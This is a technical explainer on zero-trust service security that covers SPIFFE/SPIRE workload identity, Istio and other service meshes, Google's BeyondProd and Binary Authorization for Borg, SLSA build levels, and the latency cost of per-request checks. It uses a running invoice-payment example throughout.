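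Mistakes in the selectors can give one program another's name without any break-in. Suppose an administrator registers invoices with the namespace "finance" as its only selector. A reporting tool that the trainee runs in the same namespace also matches the entry, so it receives a certificate that identifies it as invoices, and payments can't distinguish the two programs. Adding the service account as a second selector fixes this, provided the trainee can't start programs under that account. Feldman and colleagues warn that a selector is insecure if the program can change its value.

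A selector can be as specific as the cryptographic fingerprint of the program's container image, the package from which Kubernetes starts it. Then only that exact version of invoices can receive the identity. But the fingerprint changes with every release, so a person or program has to update the entry each time.

Documents in token form can be stolen in transit or from logs. The audience field limits the damage, since a token for payments won't work at another service, but a thief can still present it to payments until it expires. The risk is greater if invoices uses one token for both payments and a reporting service, because the reporting service can forward the token to payments and pass as invoices.

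SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID*, a newer specification still at the incubating stage, adds a public key to the token. The invoices service must send proof that it holds the matching private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. If the proof covers only the recipient's name, an attacker who intercepts the request could still change the amount from $4,200 to $42,000. A proof that includes the amount and the account would prevent this, as long as the payments service compares both with the request it received.

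The SPIRE server is the most sensitive part of the system because anyone who steals its signing key can make a valid certificate for any program in the trust domain, without passing node or workload attestation. A one-hour certificate lifetime doesn't help, because the thief can keep making new certificates until the other services stop accepting the key. Feldman and colleagues recommend running the server on separate hardware from ordinary services. Someone who stole the company's key could not impersonate the bank's programs, because the payments service checks their certificates against the bank's own keys.

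SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a post on the project's blog, proposes a way to recover from such a theft. A company would run two independent SPIRE servers with different signing keys, and its services would accept certificates from either. If someone stole one server's key, the company could shut that server down and rebuild it with new keys while the other kept issuing certificates. The design relies on a component that its documentation describes as not yet ready for production, although the post reports that some sites already use it in production.

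The same post describes a weakness in how agents first connect. A SPIRE agent needs the server's public key to recognize the real server, and administrators usually copy that key to the machine in a file. The file isn't secret, but an attacker who replaced it could impersonate the server. The post recommends that servers also prove their identity with a Trusted Platform Module. It objects to relying on a cloud provider for attestation, because the provider then becomes the foundation of the company's security. Feldman and colleagues accept either hardware or a cloud provider as that foundation. SPIRE can remove the stored password that other credentials depend on, but a company still has to decide whom to trust for evidence about its machines.

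### SPIRE at Uber and elsewhere

Uber's *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE* describes one of the larger installations. Uber had 4,500 services on more than 250,000 machines across four clouds, counting its own data centres. One cloud provider's identity system would not have worked across all four, so Uber included a SPIRE agent in the standard operating system image for all its machines.

Programs can't renew their certificates if the agent on their machine has failed, so Uber tests each agent every ten seconds by requesting an identity from it. At first, engineers received too many false alarms, often because a machine was briefly overloaded. They replaced the count of failures with a score that rises after each failure and falls after each success. When the score passes a threshold, the system reboots the machine if it stores no important data. Machines that store such data go through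 a separate repair process, which Uber has only partly automated.

Keeping the registration entries correct was another large job, because Uber's services move between machines constantly and several systems decide where to run them. Engineers built a "bridge" that collects these decisions and updates SPIRE, with regular checks for changes it has missed. SPIRE identifies a program mainly by labels that the launching systems attach to its container. Those systems have SPIRE identities themselves, but Uber still has to trust them to label every program correctly.

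Uber often registered an identity for a whole group of machines so that a service could start on any of them without delay. Each agent could therefore end up holding thousands of certificates. Engineers changed the agent to keep only recently used certificates in memory, which allowed about 2.5 times as many programs per group and reduced the server's processor use by 40%. An attacker who took over an agent could still request just as many identities as before. Uber had ruled out making every identity available on every machine because of this risk, but registering by group still exposes more identities than following Feldman and colleagues' advice would.

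Other adopters report use on a similar scale in less detail. In the graduation announcement from CNCF (2022), ByteDance reports securing hundreds of thousands of workloads, and HPE reports using SPIRE in the management software for supercomputers with tens of thousands of machines each. The announcement also quotes an audit by the security firm Cure53, which called SPIRE "a secure project created with security in mind". Neither this press release nor Uber's account compares stolen credentials or break-ins before and after adoption.

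The estimates of time saved are weaker still. Feldman and colleagues assume that developers spend two hours per new program obtaining credentials and one hour learning the security tools, and that SPIRE cuts the first by 95% and the second by 75%. For 200 new programs a year, that would save 530 hours. They give no measurements to support the percentages, and HPE, which employed several of them, sponsored the book.

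The book is more useful on what can slow adoption. A team whose service has callers on many other teams should expect to support both the old and new ways of connecting for more than six months. Older programs that can't use SPIFFE need a gateway, and a service on the far side of it can verify only the gateway's name, not the original caller's. Some cloud platforms run programs without giving the customer a machine to install a SPIRE agent on. For these, the SPIFFE project's blog describes a plugin that puts certificates in a secrets manager, such as AWS's, but the program still needs another way to prove it may read them.

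Even where the agent runs, each service has to request its certificate, accept renewals, present the certificate when it makes calls and verify the certificates of its callers. Uber wrote a shared library to do this, but it covers only Go and Java, the company's two main languages for such services. A company with services in many languages would need a library for each language, or a way to do this work outside the services.

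## Service meshes: mutual TLS and authorization of each call between services

If invoices and payments were two parts of one large program, the invoices part would move money by calling a procedure in the payments part. The call would stay inside one machine's memory, where no other computer could intercept or imitate it. Many companies have split such programs into small services so that separate teams can change and release each one independently. Chandramouli, Butcher and Chetal (2021), in *Attribute-based Access Control for Microservices-based Applications Using a Service Mesh*, point out that this turns procedure calls into network calls, all of which need protection. When Ana approves one bill, the invoices service may call one service to look up the supplier, another to check the order and a third to pay. If programmers build the security checks into each service, they have to maintain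 a library for each programming language and release every service again to fix a flaw.

A service mesh moves the encryption and authorization of calls out of the services and into proxies, separate programs that carry the traffic between them. Two of the best-known meshes are Linkerd, which the startup Buoyant brought to version 1.0 in April 2017, and Istio, which Google, IBM and Lyft announced a month later. Istio used Envoy, a proxy that Lyft had written for its own services. In the original design, every running copy of a service has its own proxy, called a sidecar. When an invoices service calls a payments service, for example, it sends an ordinary request. Its sidecar encrypts the request and presents the invoices service's certificate, which either SPIRE or the mesh's own certificate authority can issue. The payments sidecar checks the certificate and the request before passing the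 request on. Administrators can update the proxies without changing the services, and a central team can set rules for the whole company.

### The handshake between invoices and payments

The two sidecars begin with a handshake, an exchange of messages that sets up encryption and proves who is at each end. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, it works like this:

1. The invoices proxy picks a secret random number *a* for this connection. It sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. Both *g* and *p* are public, and *p* is a very large prime.
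2. The payments proxy picks its own secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each proxy can now combine its own secret with the other's message to calculate *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. They derive encryption keys from this shared number. An eavesdropper has seen both messages but cannot feasibly calculate it.
3. The payments proxy sends its certificate and asks for the caller's. It also signs a fingerprint of all the messages so far with its private key. The invoices proxy checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the signature on the fingerprint matches the public key in the certificate.
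4. The invoices proxy sends its own certificate and signs the exchange in the same way, and the payments proxy makes the same checks.

Real meshes usually replace the powers of *g* with a calculation on an elliptic curve, which uses much smaller numbers but is just as hard to reverse.

The signatures stop an attacker who sits between the proxies and runs a separate exchange with each. The attacker would have to use different secret numbers, so the two proxies would see different messages, and a signature made for one exchange would fail in the other. The proxies also discard *a* and *b* afterwards, so someone who records today's traffic and steals a private key next month still can't decrypt the recording.

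A genuine certificate can still belong to the wrong service. Suppose the invoices service calls payments, but an attacker with the reporting tool's key and certificate diverts the traffic to his own server. According to Istio's *Security* page, the calling proxy has a list of which identities may run each service. Reporting is not on the list for payments, so the invoices proxy ends the connection. The check is weaker for traffic that doesn't use HTTP, because the proxy can then rely only on the destination's network address, and an attacker may have falsified the directory that supplied it.

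After the handshake, the payments proxy has verified that its caller is invoices, but it hasn't yet decided whether invoices may pay anyone.

### Deciding on each request

The proxies keep the connection open and may send hundreds of requests over it without another handshake. A rule at layer 4, which deals with connections, can let the invoices service connect to the payments service. Only a proxy that works at layer 7, where it can read the requests, can distinguish an instruction to pay a supplier from one to delete the payment history. A company can therefore turn on mutual TLS everywhere and still have no per-request authorization.

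Ana's company could give the payments proxy this rule:

```
for requests to payments:
    allow if  caller = spiffe://prod.example.com/invoices
         and  method = POST
         and  path   = /payments
    otherwise refuse
```

The proxy reads the caller's name from the certificate and the method and path from the request. In this example, the invoices service may submit a new payment with POST, the HTTP method for sending data. The proxy refuses a GET request from invoices to read old payments, and it refuses a POST from the reporting tool. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend rules this specific, but accept, as a minimum, rules that let all services in one namespace call those in another.

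The last line of the rule, "otherwise refuse", is called default deny, and Istio does not apply it automatically. A service with no access policies accepts every request. Istio refuses requests by default only when administrators have applied at least one ALLOW policy to the service. If they write only a DENY policy against the reporting tool, every other program that can reach the payments service may still call it.

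An ALLOW policy with no rules matches no requests, so administrators can use it to refuse everything that another policy doesn't allow. If someone mistakenly adds an empty rule, written `- {}`, the policy matches every request and opens the service to everyone. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend a default policy for the whole mesh that rejects unauthenticated requests, requires both service and user credentials, and blocks calls between namespaces unless another policy permits them.

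Istio checks CUSTOM policies first, then DENY, then ALLOW. CUSTOM policies send the decision to an outside program. If that program refuses the request, or a DENY policy matches it, no ALLOW policy can let it through. During a break-in, administrators can therefore cut off payments with one DENY policy and leave their other rules in place. Istio sends new policies to the proxies almost in real time, but the proxies may not all receive them at the same moment.

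These rules also depend on strict mutual TLS. By default, Istio runs in "permissive" mode, which accepts both encrypted and unencrypted requests so that a company can convert its services gradually. An unencrypted request has no certificate to identify the caller. The ALLOW rule above would refuse it, but a DENY rule against the reporting tool wouldn't match the tool's unencrypted requests. Istio's developers strongly recommend strict mode for any rule that depends on the caller's identity.

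### Asking an external policy engine

The proxy's built-in rules cannot easily compare the amount of a bill with Ana's limit. For such decisions, the proxy can call an external policy engine such as Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that evaluates rules written in its own language. The proxy sends OPA the caller, the user and the request, including the body if the rule depends on the amount. OPA looks up Ana's limit of 10,000 dollars, compares it with the 4,200 dollars in the request and returns "allow". In this setup, OPA is the policy decision point and the proxy remains the policy enforcement point.

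Chandramouli and colleagues warn that calling a central engine at every step can add significant overhead and that its failure could affect many services at once. Administrators also have to decide whether the proxies refuse or allow requests when the engine doesn't respond. Refusing them all leaves the company unable to pay anyone, while allowing them lets an attacker disable the check by overloading the engine. Running a copy of OPA beside each proxy avoids relying on a central engine, but every copy then needs current rules and data. The engine could also prepare lists of permitted actions in advance for the proxies to store.

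### Passing Ana's token along

The mesh rule doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. The trainee who got the invoices service to resend a failed payment to his friend would still succeed, because the rule allows a POST to `/payments` with the invoices service's certificate.

To refuse his request, payments needs evidence about the user. Chandramouli and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the gateway at the edge of the mesh exchanges the user's outside credential for an internal one, usually a signed JSON Web Token (JWT). The token might name Ana as the user, the company's sign-in system as the issuer and "invoice-approver" as her role, along with an expiry time and an audience. Invoices attaches the token to its request to payments. The payments proxy verifies the issuer's signature, checks the other details and applies two more conditions:

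```
         and  token issuer = https://login.example.com
         and  token role   = invoice-approver
```

When the trainee saves his change, the invoices service attaches his token to the new payment request. The token lists his role as "invoice-entry", so the proxy refuses the request. The invoices service can't change the role in the token without invalidating its signature.

The mesh can't attach the token by itself because the invoices proxy handles requests from many people at once and can't reliably match outgoing payments to incoming requests. The programmers of invoices have to write code that copies the right token to each outgoing payment. Suppose their code stores Ana's token when she first approves the bill and reuses it when the payment is resent. If the trainee changes the account number before the payment is resent, invoices sends the changed request with Ana's token, every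 check passes, and his friend gets the money.

A missing token can cause the same problem. Istio rejects an invalid token but, by default, accepts a request with no token. If the administrators configure the proxy to verify tokens but forget to add a rule requiring one, a bug that drops the trainee's token will let his payment through.

Chandramouli and colleagues recommend that all application traffic carry user credentials, but this rule would block the monthly rent payment, which the invoices service makes without a user. The company could allow the invoices service to call a separate path, `/payments/rent`, without a token. The payments service should then accept only the landlord's account number on that path, so that nobody can use it to pay anyone else.

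Shared approvals are also hard to support. If a large bill needs approval from both Ana and her manager, the invoices service can't simply attach both their tokens to the request, because Istio doesn't support requests with more than one valid token. It can't determine which user such a request is for.

### Careless forwarding

An internal JWT is usually a bearer token, so any service that receives Ana's token can use it. Suppose the invoices service attaches it to every call, including calls to a reporting tool that an attacker controls. If the rule for payments checks only the user, the attacker can present Ana's token and pay himself. If the rule also requires the caller to be invoices, the proxy rejects his call because his certificate identifies the caller as reporting. But he can still use the token at any service that accepts calls from reporting, such as one that stores suppliers'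 bank details.

As with SPIFFE's tokens, a narrower audience limits the damage. Invoices can obtain one token for payments and a different one for the reporting tool, or send the tool none if it doesn't need to know who the user is. This requires more calls to the token issuer. Short lifetimes also help, but if Ana leaves the company at noon and her token expires at one, a proxy that only verifies the signature will keep accepting it for an hour. Chandramouli and colleagues suggest that services ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, but this requires the network call that local verification was meant to avoid.

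None of these measures protects Ana if an attacker hijacks the invoices service. The service legitimately receives the tokens of everyone who uses it and can present them to the payments service under its own name. The attacker could submit payments for Ana, up to her limit, until her token expired.

### Where the private keys are kept

In the sidecar design, the proxy runs in the same pod as the service. A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together on one machine. The private key for the invoices service is in the proxy's memory. According to Istio's *Security Model*, administrators should assume that an attacker who takes over the service has also taken over its sidecar. The attacker can then copy the key and use it from another machine until the certificate expires.

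An attacker in the invoices service can also send traffic around its sidecar proxy. Istio doesn't guarantee that a service's outgoing traffic goes through its proxy, although Chandramouli and colleagues describe mesh proxies as impossible to bypass. Even if the attacker evades the invoices proxy, the payments proxy still enforces its own rules on incoming requests. But he can send stolen data to the internet unless the company blocks that traffic separately.

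Istio introduced another design, ambient mode, in 2022. Each machine, which Kubernetes calls a node, runs a shared layer 4 proxy called ztunnel that keeps the private keys and handles mutual TLS for all the pods on that node. Services that need rules about individual requests also get a waypoint, a separate layer 7 proxy based on Envoy. Ztunnel alone can restrict the payments service to connections from the invoices service, but the company needs a waypoint to enforce the POST rule.

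The two designs expose different things when an attacker breaks in:

| What the attacker controls | Sidecar design | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| The invoices program | Can copy the invoices key | Can make calls as invoices through ztunnel, but can't copy the key |
| The proxy that holds the invoices key | The invoices key | The keys of every service in the mesh on that node |
| The layer 7 proxy for payments | The payments key and the requests to that copy of payments | All requests through the waypoint, but not the payments key |
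| The whole node | The keys of every service in the mesh on that node | The same keys, and the traffic of any waypoints there |

A node break-in therefore exposes the same service keys in both designs. It does not expose the keys of services that run only on other nodes, because Istio issues each ztunnel certificates only for pods on its own node. A compromised waypoint can add to the damage because it may serve pods on other nodes. An attacker who controlled the waypoint for the payments service could change the amount in a request from $4,200 to $42,000 after the invoices service had sent it.

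Jackson, Kohavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive*, argue for ambient mode, which they helped design. Most of Envoy's past vulnerabilities were in its layer 7 code, which ztunnel doesn't contain. They accept that breaking into ztunnel exposes more keys than breaking into a sidecar, but say that an attacker who finds a serious flaw in one sidecar can probably exploit it in the others. Platform teams can also patch a shared proxy along with the node, whereas updating sidecars means restarting the services beside them.

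The NIST draft *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan, 2024) scored the designs against ten threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, each rated from one to three. For a compromised layer 4 proxy, sidecars scored 2 (impact 1, likelihood 2) and ambient mode scored 3 (impact 3, likelihood 1). A third design, with one proxy per node for both layers, scored 9 because a flaw in the layer 7 code could expose every service on the node. In response to the argument about repeated attacks, the draft says an attacker would have to break into many sidecars separately, which gives defenders more chances to notice.

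Three experts assigned these scores, and at least one score looks inconsistent. The draft describes a compromised application as equally likely in every design, yet rates that likelihood 1 for sidecars and 2 for the others. With equal ratings, ambient mode would score best on that threat, as its handling of keys would suggest. The draft recommends sidecars for the most critical applications because sidecars isolate services from one another, and it describes ambient mode as probably the best compromise for medium-risk applications. Under that advice, payments would use a sidecar. NIST (2024) released the final version that October.

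The case for ambient mode depends heavily on the quality of ztunnel. The nonprofit OSTIF hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it, and OSTIF's *istio ztunnel audit complete* reports "reasonable assurance" that ambient mode is a secure alternative to sidecars. Box (2025), in *Istio publishes results of ztunnel security audit*, announced that ztunnel had passed "with flying colors". Two consultants spent two engineer-weeks on the audit, which is enough to find obvious mistakes in a small program but not to rule out subtle ones.

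Both designs also depend on istiod, the central program that configures Istio's proxies and, in a standard installation, signs their certificates. Someone who takes over istiod can issue a certificate for any service and change any rule. According to Istio, an attacker with an account that can edit the mesh's traffic routes may also be able to redirect requests to their own service.

An attacker could instead slip a few lines into the invoices service's source code and wait for the next release. Kubernetes would start the altered program under the usual service account, and the mesh would give it a genuine identity. Its payment requests would carry Ana's token and satisfy the POST rule.

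## BeyondProd: tying trust in a service to reviewed code, from 2019

Google made its certificates depend on a program's code as well as the account it runs under, to stop altered code from getting a genuine identity. In December 2019 it published a description of BeyondProd, its controls for services in its data centres. Google bases trust in a service on its identity, the hardware it runs on and its code provenance, a verifiable record of which reviewed source and which build produced the program. BeyondProd does not trust a service because of its network address or machine name, just as BeyondCorp had stopped trusting laptops for being on the office network.

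Google still protects the edge of its network, mainly to keep out unauthorized traffic from the internet and floods of requests meant to overwhelm its services. Getting past that edge doesn't give a caller permission to use anything inside.

### Ana's payment under BeyondProd

Suppose Ana's company runs its services the way Google does. When Ana approves the bill for 4,200 dollars, her browser connects to the Google Front End, a proxy at the edge of the network. The proxy terminates her encrypted connection and forwards her request to the invoices service.

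The front end and the services call one another over Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), formerly called LOAS. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) describes it as similar in concept to mutual TLS. An ALTS identity generally belongs to a service rather than a machine, so Google can move a service or run more copies of it without rewriting the rules about who may call it. SecurityWeek cites a Google figure on the order of ten billion calls a second. Google built ALTS into the library its services already used to call one another, so most teams could adopt it with little work.

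A service can get an ALTS certificate only on a machine that has started up correctly. During startup, the machine checks the signatures on its firmware and operating system kernel, using a Google security chip called Titan if it has one. The machine can't decrypt its credential unless these checks succeed, and it needs that credential to receive certificates for the services it runs. These startup checks can catch tampering that SPIRE's machine attestation misses.

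The invoices service now has a central authentication service verify Ana's sign-in. The authentication service returns an end-user context ticket, a short-lived, tamper-resistant record of whose request this is, and the invoices service sends it to the payments service with the request. The ticket takes the place of Ana's credential, which BeyondCorp's proxy removed.

Payments applies a set of rules that Google calls service access management. It checks that:

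1. invoices has a valid certificate that nobody has revoked;
2. invoices may call payments and present users' tickets to it;
3. Ana's ticket is valid;
4. Ana has the right to what the request asks for.

If any check fails, payments refuses the request. If payments has to call another service, such as the company's ledger, it forwards the ticket, and the ledger makes the same checks with payments as the caller.

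The rule about presenting tickets makes a stolen ticket less useful, because the thief must also control a service that is allowed to present tickets to the payments service. But tickets, like the tokens in a service mesh, don't protect Ana if an attacker takes over the invoices service, and they don't show that she approved a particular amount.

A valid certificate establishes the caller's name. According to Google, it also implies that the caller is running on a trusted machine and that its code passed the company's checks. The payments service relies on the system that issues certificates to refuse any program whose code has not passed those checks, so it never inspects the invoices service's code itself.

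### From a code change to a certificate

Borg, which inspired Kubernetes, starts and manages programs on Google's machines. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks whether a program may run under a particular service's identity. Suppose an engineer fixes an error in how the payments service rounds foreign currency amounts. In its paper on BAB, Google describes the steps between writing such a fix and running it in the service.

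The engineer submits the change to the central repository, which holds most of Google's source code. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and the owners of the system have to agree to it.

A central build system then compiles the approved source in an environment the engineer can't reach. It produces the provenance, a signed certificate that lists the source code, the other software that went into the build, the build settings and a cryptographic hash of the finished program. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. Since a build can run almost any command, the system also isolates builds from one another so that a malicious build can't tamper with the payments build running beside it.

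The engineer now asks Borg to run the new version. Borg's central controller issues the ALTS certificates, and before issuing one for payments it asks BAB whether the program complies with the payments policy. The team that owns payments wrote this policy when it set up the service, and any change to the policy needs a review too. By default, a policy has three requirements:

- The company can trace the program back to source code that people can read, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
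- The build used source from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that a second engineer reviewed it.
- The settings for the deployment went through the same review as the code.

Changing a setting can be as dangerous as changing code. If the payments service reads the bank server's address from a setting, anyone who can freely edit that setting can redirect the company's payments without changing the program.

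If the program complies, Borg starts it with a payments certificate and gradually moves traffic to it from the old version. A BAB policy describes how engineers must produce the program, so the next properly reviewed release passes under the same policy, whereas a SPIRE entry tied to one exact version would need an update.

### Enforcement and emergency overrides

A team that adopts BAB starts in audit-only mode, which records violations without blocking anything, as BeyondCorp's simulator did in logging mode. After fixing the problems, the team switches to enforcement, and Borg refuses to start any program that violates the policy. Google's rules require BAB for identities with access to user data or other sensitive information. A service without such access may have a looser policy or turn BAB off. In rare cases, a team with a good enough reason can opt out of enforcement at deployment.

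BAB also checks running programs against the current policies at least once a day, since a team may have tightened its policy after a program started. When BAB finds a violation, it notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with it themselves.

Suppose payments breaks down and nobody has reviewed the only fix. An engineer can set an emergency flag to make Borg run the fix anyway, but has to submit a written justification. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both Google's central security team and the team that owns payments. The regular checks also look for programs that engineers started this way. Engineers can also use the flag when BAB itself fails, because they otherwise couldn't deploy anything that depends on its approval.

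With the override, Google relies on detecting misuse rather than preventing it. A dishonest engineer could run code that empties the company's account before anyone reads the notification, although the engineer would leave behind a snapshot of the code and a false justification. In its paper, Google doesn't report how often engineers use the flag or how quickly the security team responds.

### An engineer tries to steal from payments

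Google built BAB mainly to reduce insider risk, which covers both employees who abuse their access and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Suppose an engineer who helps run the payments service writes a version that sends one payment in every thousand to his own account. An ordinary check on who may deploy the service would let him through, because deploying it is part of his job. BAB applies its policy even to people with permission to deploy.

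| What he tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Compiles the program on his laptop and asks Borg to run it as payments | BAB finds no provenance from the official build system and rejects the program |
| Runs the official build system on a private copy of the source | The provenance is genuine but shows the wrong source, so BAB rejects the program |
| Alters the program after an honest build | The program no longer matches the hash in its provenance, so BAB rejects it |
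| Changes the bank's address in the settings at deployment | The new setting has no review behind it, so BAB rejects the deployment |
| Loosens the payments policy | A second engineer has to approve the change |
| Runs the program under a test identity | Borg may start it, but services that accept calls only from payments refuse it |

When BAB rejects the program, Borg doesn't start it, and it never receives a payments certificate.

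Apart from using the emergency flag, the engineer's best option is to submit the code that steals the money for review and get it approved. He could share the money with the reviewer, disguise the theft as an innocent mistake in a long and tedious change, or choose a colleague who approves everything without reading it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification that incorporates key ideas from BAB, lists all three as threats it does not currently address. A company can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but the specification warns of diminishing returns.

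An honest mistake can also get through. If a reviewer misses the bug that makes invoices resend the trainee's altered payment with Ana's credential, the build system will record the source accurately and BAB will approve the program. Every check in BeyondProd will have worked as designed, but the trainee's friend can still get the money while Ana's ticket is valid.

Software from outside Google gets less scrutiny. When Google imports an update to an open-source library, it checks that the update is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but it often can't review every change the library's developers made. Google runs less trusted outside programs under stronger isolation, so that an attacker who takes one over will find it harder to reach anything else on the machine.

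### SLSA, the public version

Google proposed SLSA with the OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security. In *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd*, Brewer and Venables present SLSA as the third step in one programme. BeyondCorp dealt with people's access to resources, BeyondProd dealt with calls between services, and SLSA extends the approach to software that companies obtain from one another.

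The current version of SLSA is 1.2, released on 24 November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It grades software on two tracks, one for how developers build a program and one for how they change its source. Software at level 0 meets none of the requirements.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists and shows how the build worked | A version control system stores the source |
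| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The system preserves the full history and records who made each change |
| 3 | A hardened build platform resists tampering during the build | The system continuously enforces the organization's own rules |
| 4 | None yet | Two trusted people must agree to each change |

The first version of SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4. According to SLSA's *Build* page, version 1.0 dropped the source requirements to focus on builds, and version 1.2 brought them back.

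Past attacks show why both tracks are necessary. A contractor working on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used his access to the repository to add code that redirected funds to himself. SLSA suggests that a second reviewer could have caught it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the intruders compromised the build platform so that it inserted malicious code during each build, which reviewing the source would not have revealed.

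A SLSA level is evidence about a program, and somebody has to check that evidence before running the program. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, says SLSA catches policy violations at deployment only "when verification is enforced". If Ana's company gave payments perfect provenance but let Kubernetes start programs without checking it, the dishonest engineer could still run the version from his laptop.

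A program's level also doesn't cover the libraries inside it. Payments could reach the top of both tracks while containing a library that anyone on the internet can edit. Separate tracks for dependencies and for the build environment are still in development. SLSA's *Source* page also lets an organization permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that updates libraries automatically, from two-party review. An attacker who gains control of that robot could submit code without a second person seeing it, though under SLSA no one person should be able to influence the robot's code or identity.

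Companies other than Google use the levels. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, writes that the software company SAS aimed for Build level 3 in most releases and treated Source level 4 as its standard for production code. SAS wanted to meet US government requirements for suppliers, and Smith found SLSA more useful than the requirements because it turned them into specific technical steps. He doesn't measure whether SAS suffered fewer attacks.

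### Evidence from outside Google

Google wrote the description of BeyondProd and BAB, last updated in May 2024, and sells its cloud customers products based on the same ideas. The description doesn't report how many unauthorized programs BAB has blocked or compare insider incidents before and after Google introduced it. InfoQ's *Google Publishes Its BeyondProd Cloud-Native Security Model* mostly restates Google's paper, but it cautions that the change would be neither easy nor free for other organizations, since Google had spent years on its internal tools.

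Google's engineers also had an unusually easy starting point, because most teams already shared one repository, one build system and one deployment system, and routinely reviewed one another's code. A company with several build systems would have to secure each one or persuade its teams to move to a single system. The OWASP slides recommend introducing the controls one team at a time, because missing provenance records and failed signature checks begin to stop builds as soon as a company turns the controls on.

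### What reviewers can predict

When Google announced BAB, it described a move from "job identity" to "code identity". Under job identity, the payments service trusts the name "invoices", and therefore every employee who can run a program under that name. Under code identity, it trusts a specific piece of reviewed code "to have specific semantics", meaning to do certain things and not others. SLSA gives a similar reason for trusting code over people: code stays the same while someone analyses it, whereas people make mistakes, lose their passwords and occasionally turn malicious.

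This works only if a reviewer can learn from the code roughly what the service will do. In the ordinary invoices program, a reviewer can find each line that calls payments and work out when it runs. The reviewer may miss a flaw, but the source and settings contain everything needed to predict the program's behaviour. For some work that doesn't suit human review before deployment, including the iterative development of machine learning code, Google uses other controls instead. If an AI agent takes over invoices, a reviewer can read all the software around the model and still not know whom it will pay, because that depends partly on what the suppliers write in their bills.

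## What it costs to check every request

Under BeyondProd, the payments service checks every request it receives, as does each service it calls, and each check takes time. If a check depends on another service, the payments service stops working whenever that service does. The payments service can reuse saved results instead of repeating the check, but it may then keep accepting a caller whose access the company has withdrawn.

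### Delay inside the service mesh

Mutual TLS adds very little delay by itself. Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, sent requests to a simple web server that waited 200 milliseconds before each reply to imitate real work. Without a service mesh, turning on mutual TLS raised the 99th percentile response time (the time within which 99% of requests finish) by at most 3%, but it raised processor and memory use by up to 100%.

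They then tested four meshes on a Kubernetes cluster of rented machines, including Cilium, which does much of its work in the operating system's kernel. In one test, 1,600 connections carried 3,200 requests a second between two machines. The 99th percentile was 220 ms without a mesh, and each mesh added to it:

| Mesh | Added delay at the 99th percentile | Added processor cores, both ends | Added memory, both ends |
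|---|---|---|---|
| Istio with sidecars | 370 ms | 1.48 | 528 MiB |
| Istio in ambient mode | 30 ms | 0.47 | 183 MiB |
| Linkerd (sidecars) | 80 ms | 0.37 | 108 MiB |
| Cilium (one shared agent per machine) | 220 ms | 0.13 | 187 MiB |

Encryption did not cause Istio's long delay. In a separate test, Bremler Barr and colleagues measured how many requests Istio's sidecars could handle. Turning off mutual TLS made little difference, but when they also stopped the sidecars from reading the HTTP requests, the sidecars handled nearly five times as many.

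The comparison favors ambient mode because the test used only ztunnel, which doesn't read requests. Ana's company would also need a waypoint for its POST rule, and the table doesn't include that overhead.

*Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) found a similar difference within a single mesh. When Cilium checked individual HTTP requests instead of connections, latency (the wait for a reply) and processor use both roughly tripled. Parsing the requests (splitting them into parts such as the method and path) accounted for 62 to 77% of the extra latency. Much of this work is redundant because the receiving service parses every request again.

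One prototype uses a library inside the receiving service to check each request after the service has parsed it. In tests on a train-booking application with 126 access rules across 37 services, it had lower latency than Istio, Linkerd and ordinary Cilium. But the tests all ran on one eight-core machine, and the prototype works only with a common Java framework, so it brings back the need for a library in each language.

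*MANATEE* (2026), a paper about testing software for mobile phone networks, provides a newer comparison of Istio's two designs. In sudden bursts of traffic, sidecars were 61% slower than ambient mode, which was 11% slower than no mesh. When traffic rose gradually, sidecars were only 11% slower than ambient mode, but ambient mode was 53% slower than no mesh. In absolute terms, the added latency stayed well below 1 ms.

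That is far from the 370 ms in the table. The sidecars in that test were probably close to overload, because they handled only 6,868 requests a second when the target was 12,800. The two studies also got different results for Cilium, which added 220 ms in one and was faster than no mesh in the other. A company can't predict its own delay from either study and would have to test with its own traffic.

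### Delay from asking a decision service

None of these figures includes a call to an outside policy engine. Suppose Ana's click sets off 20 calls between services, one after another, and each receiving proxy queries a remote engine that takes 5 ms to respond. The checks add 20 × 5 = 100 ms. The delay would add up in the same way for an AI agent that makes dozens of tool calls to carry out one instruction.

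The proxies can save recent answers in a cache, a store in their own memory. If they find 95% of the answers there in 0.1 ms each, and the other 5% still take 5 ms, the expected delay is:

20 × (0.95 × 0.1 ms + 0.05 × 5 ms) = 6.9 ms

If a click needs 20 authorization answers and each has an independent 95% chance of being in the cache, clicks need one remote check on average. All 20 answers are cached for only 36% of clicks (0.95²⁰), and the other 64% wait for at least one remote check.

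A cache helps only when the same question comes up again. The system may check thousands of times a day whether the invoices service can POST to `/payments`, but Ana may never again pay the same supplier exactly $4,217.50. If programmers leave the amount out of the saved question to get more matches, an earlier "allow" for $4,200 will also let through a payment of $42,000. It is safer to cache Ana's limit and compare each new amount with it.

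Occasional slow checks also add up. If each of the 20 checks behind a click has a 1% chance of being slow, about 18% of clicks (1 − 0.99²⁰) will be slowed by at least one check.

### Zanzibar, Google's shared permission service

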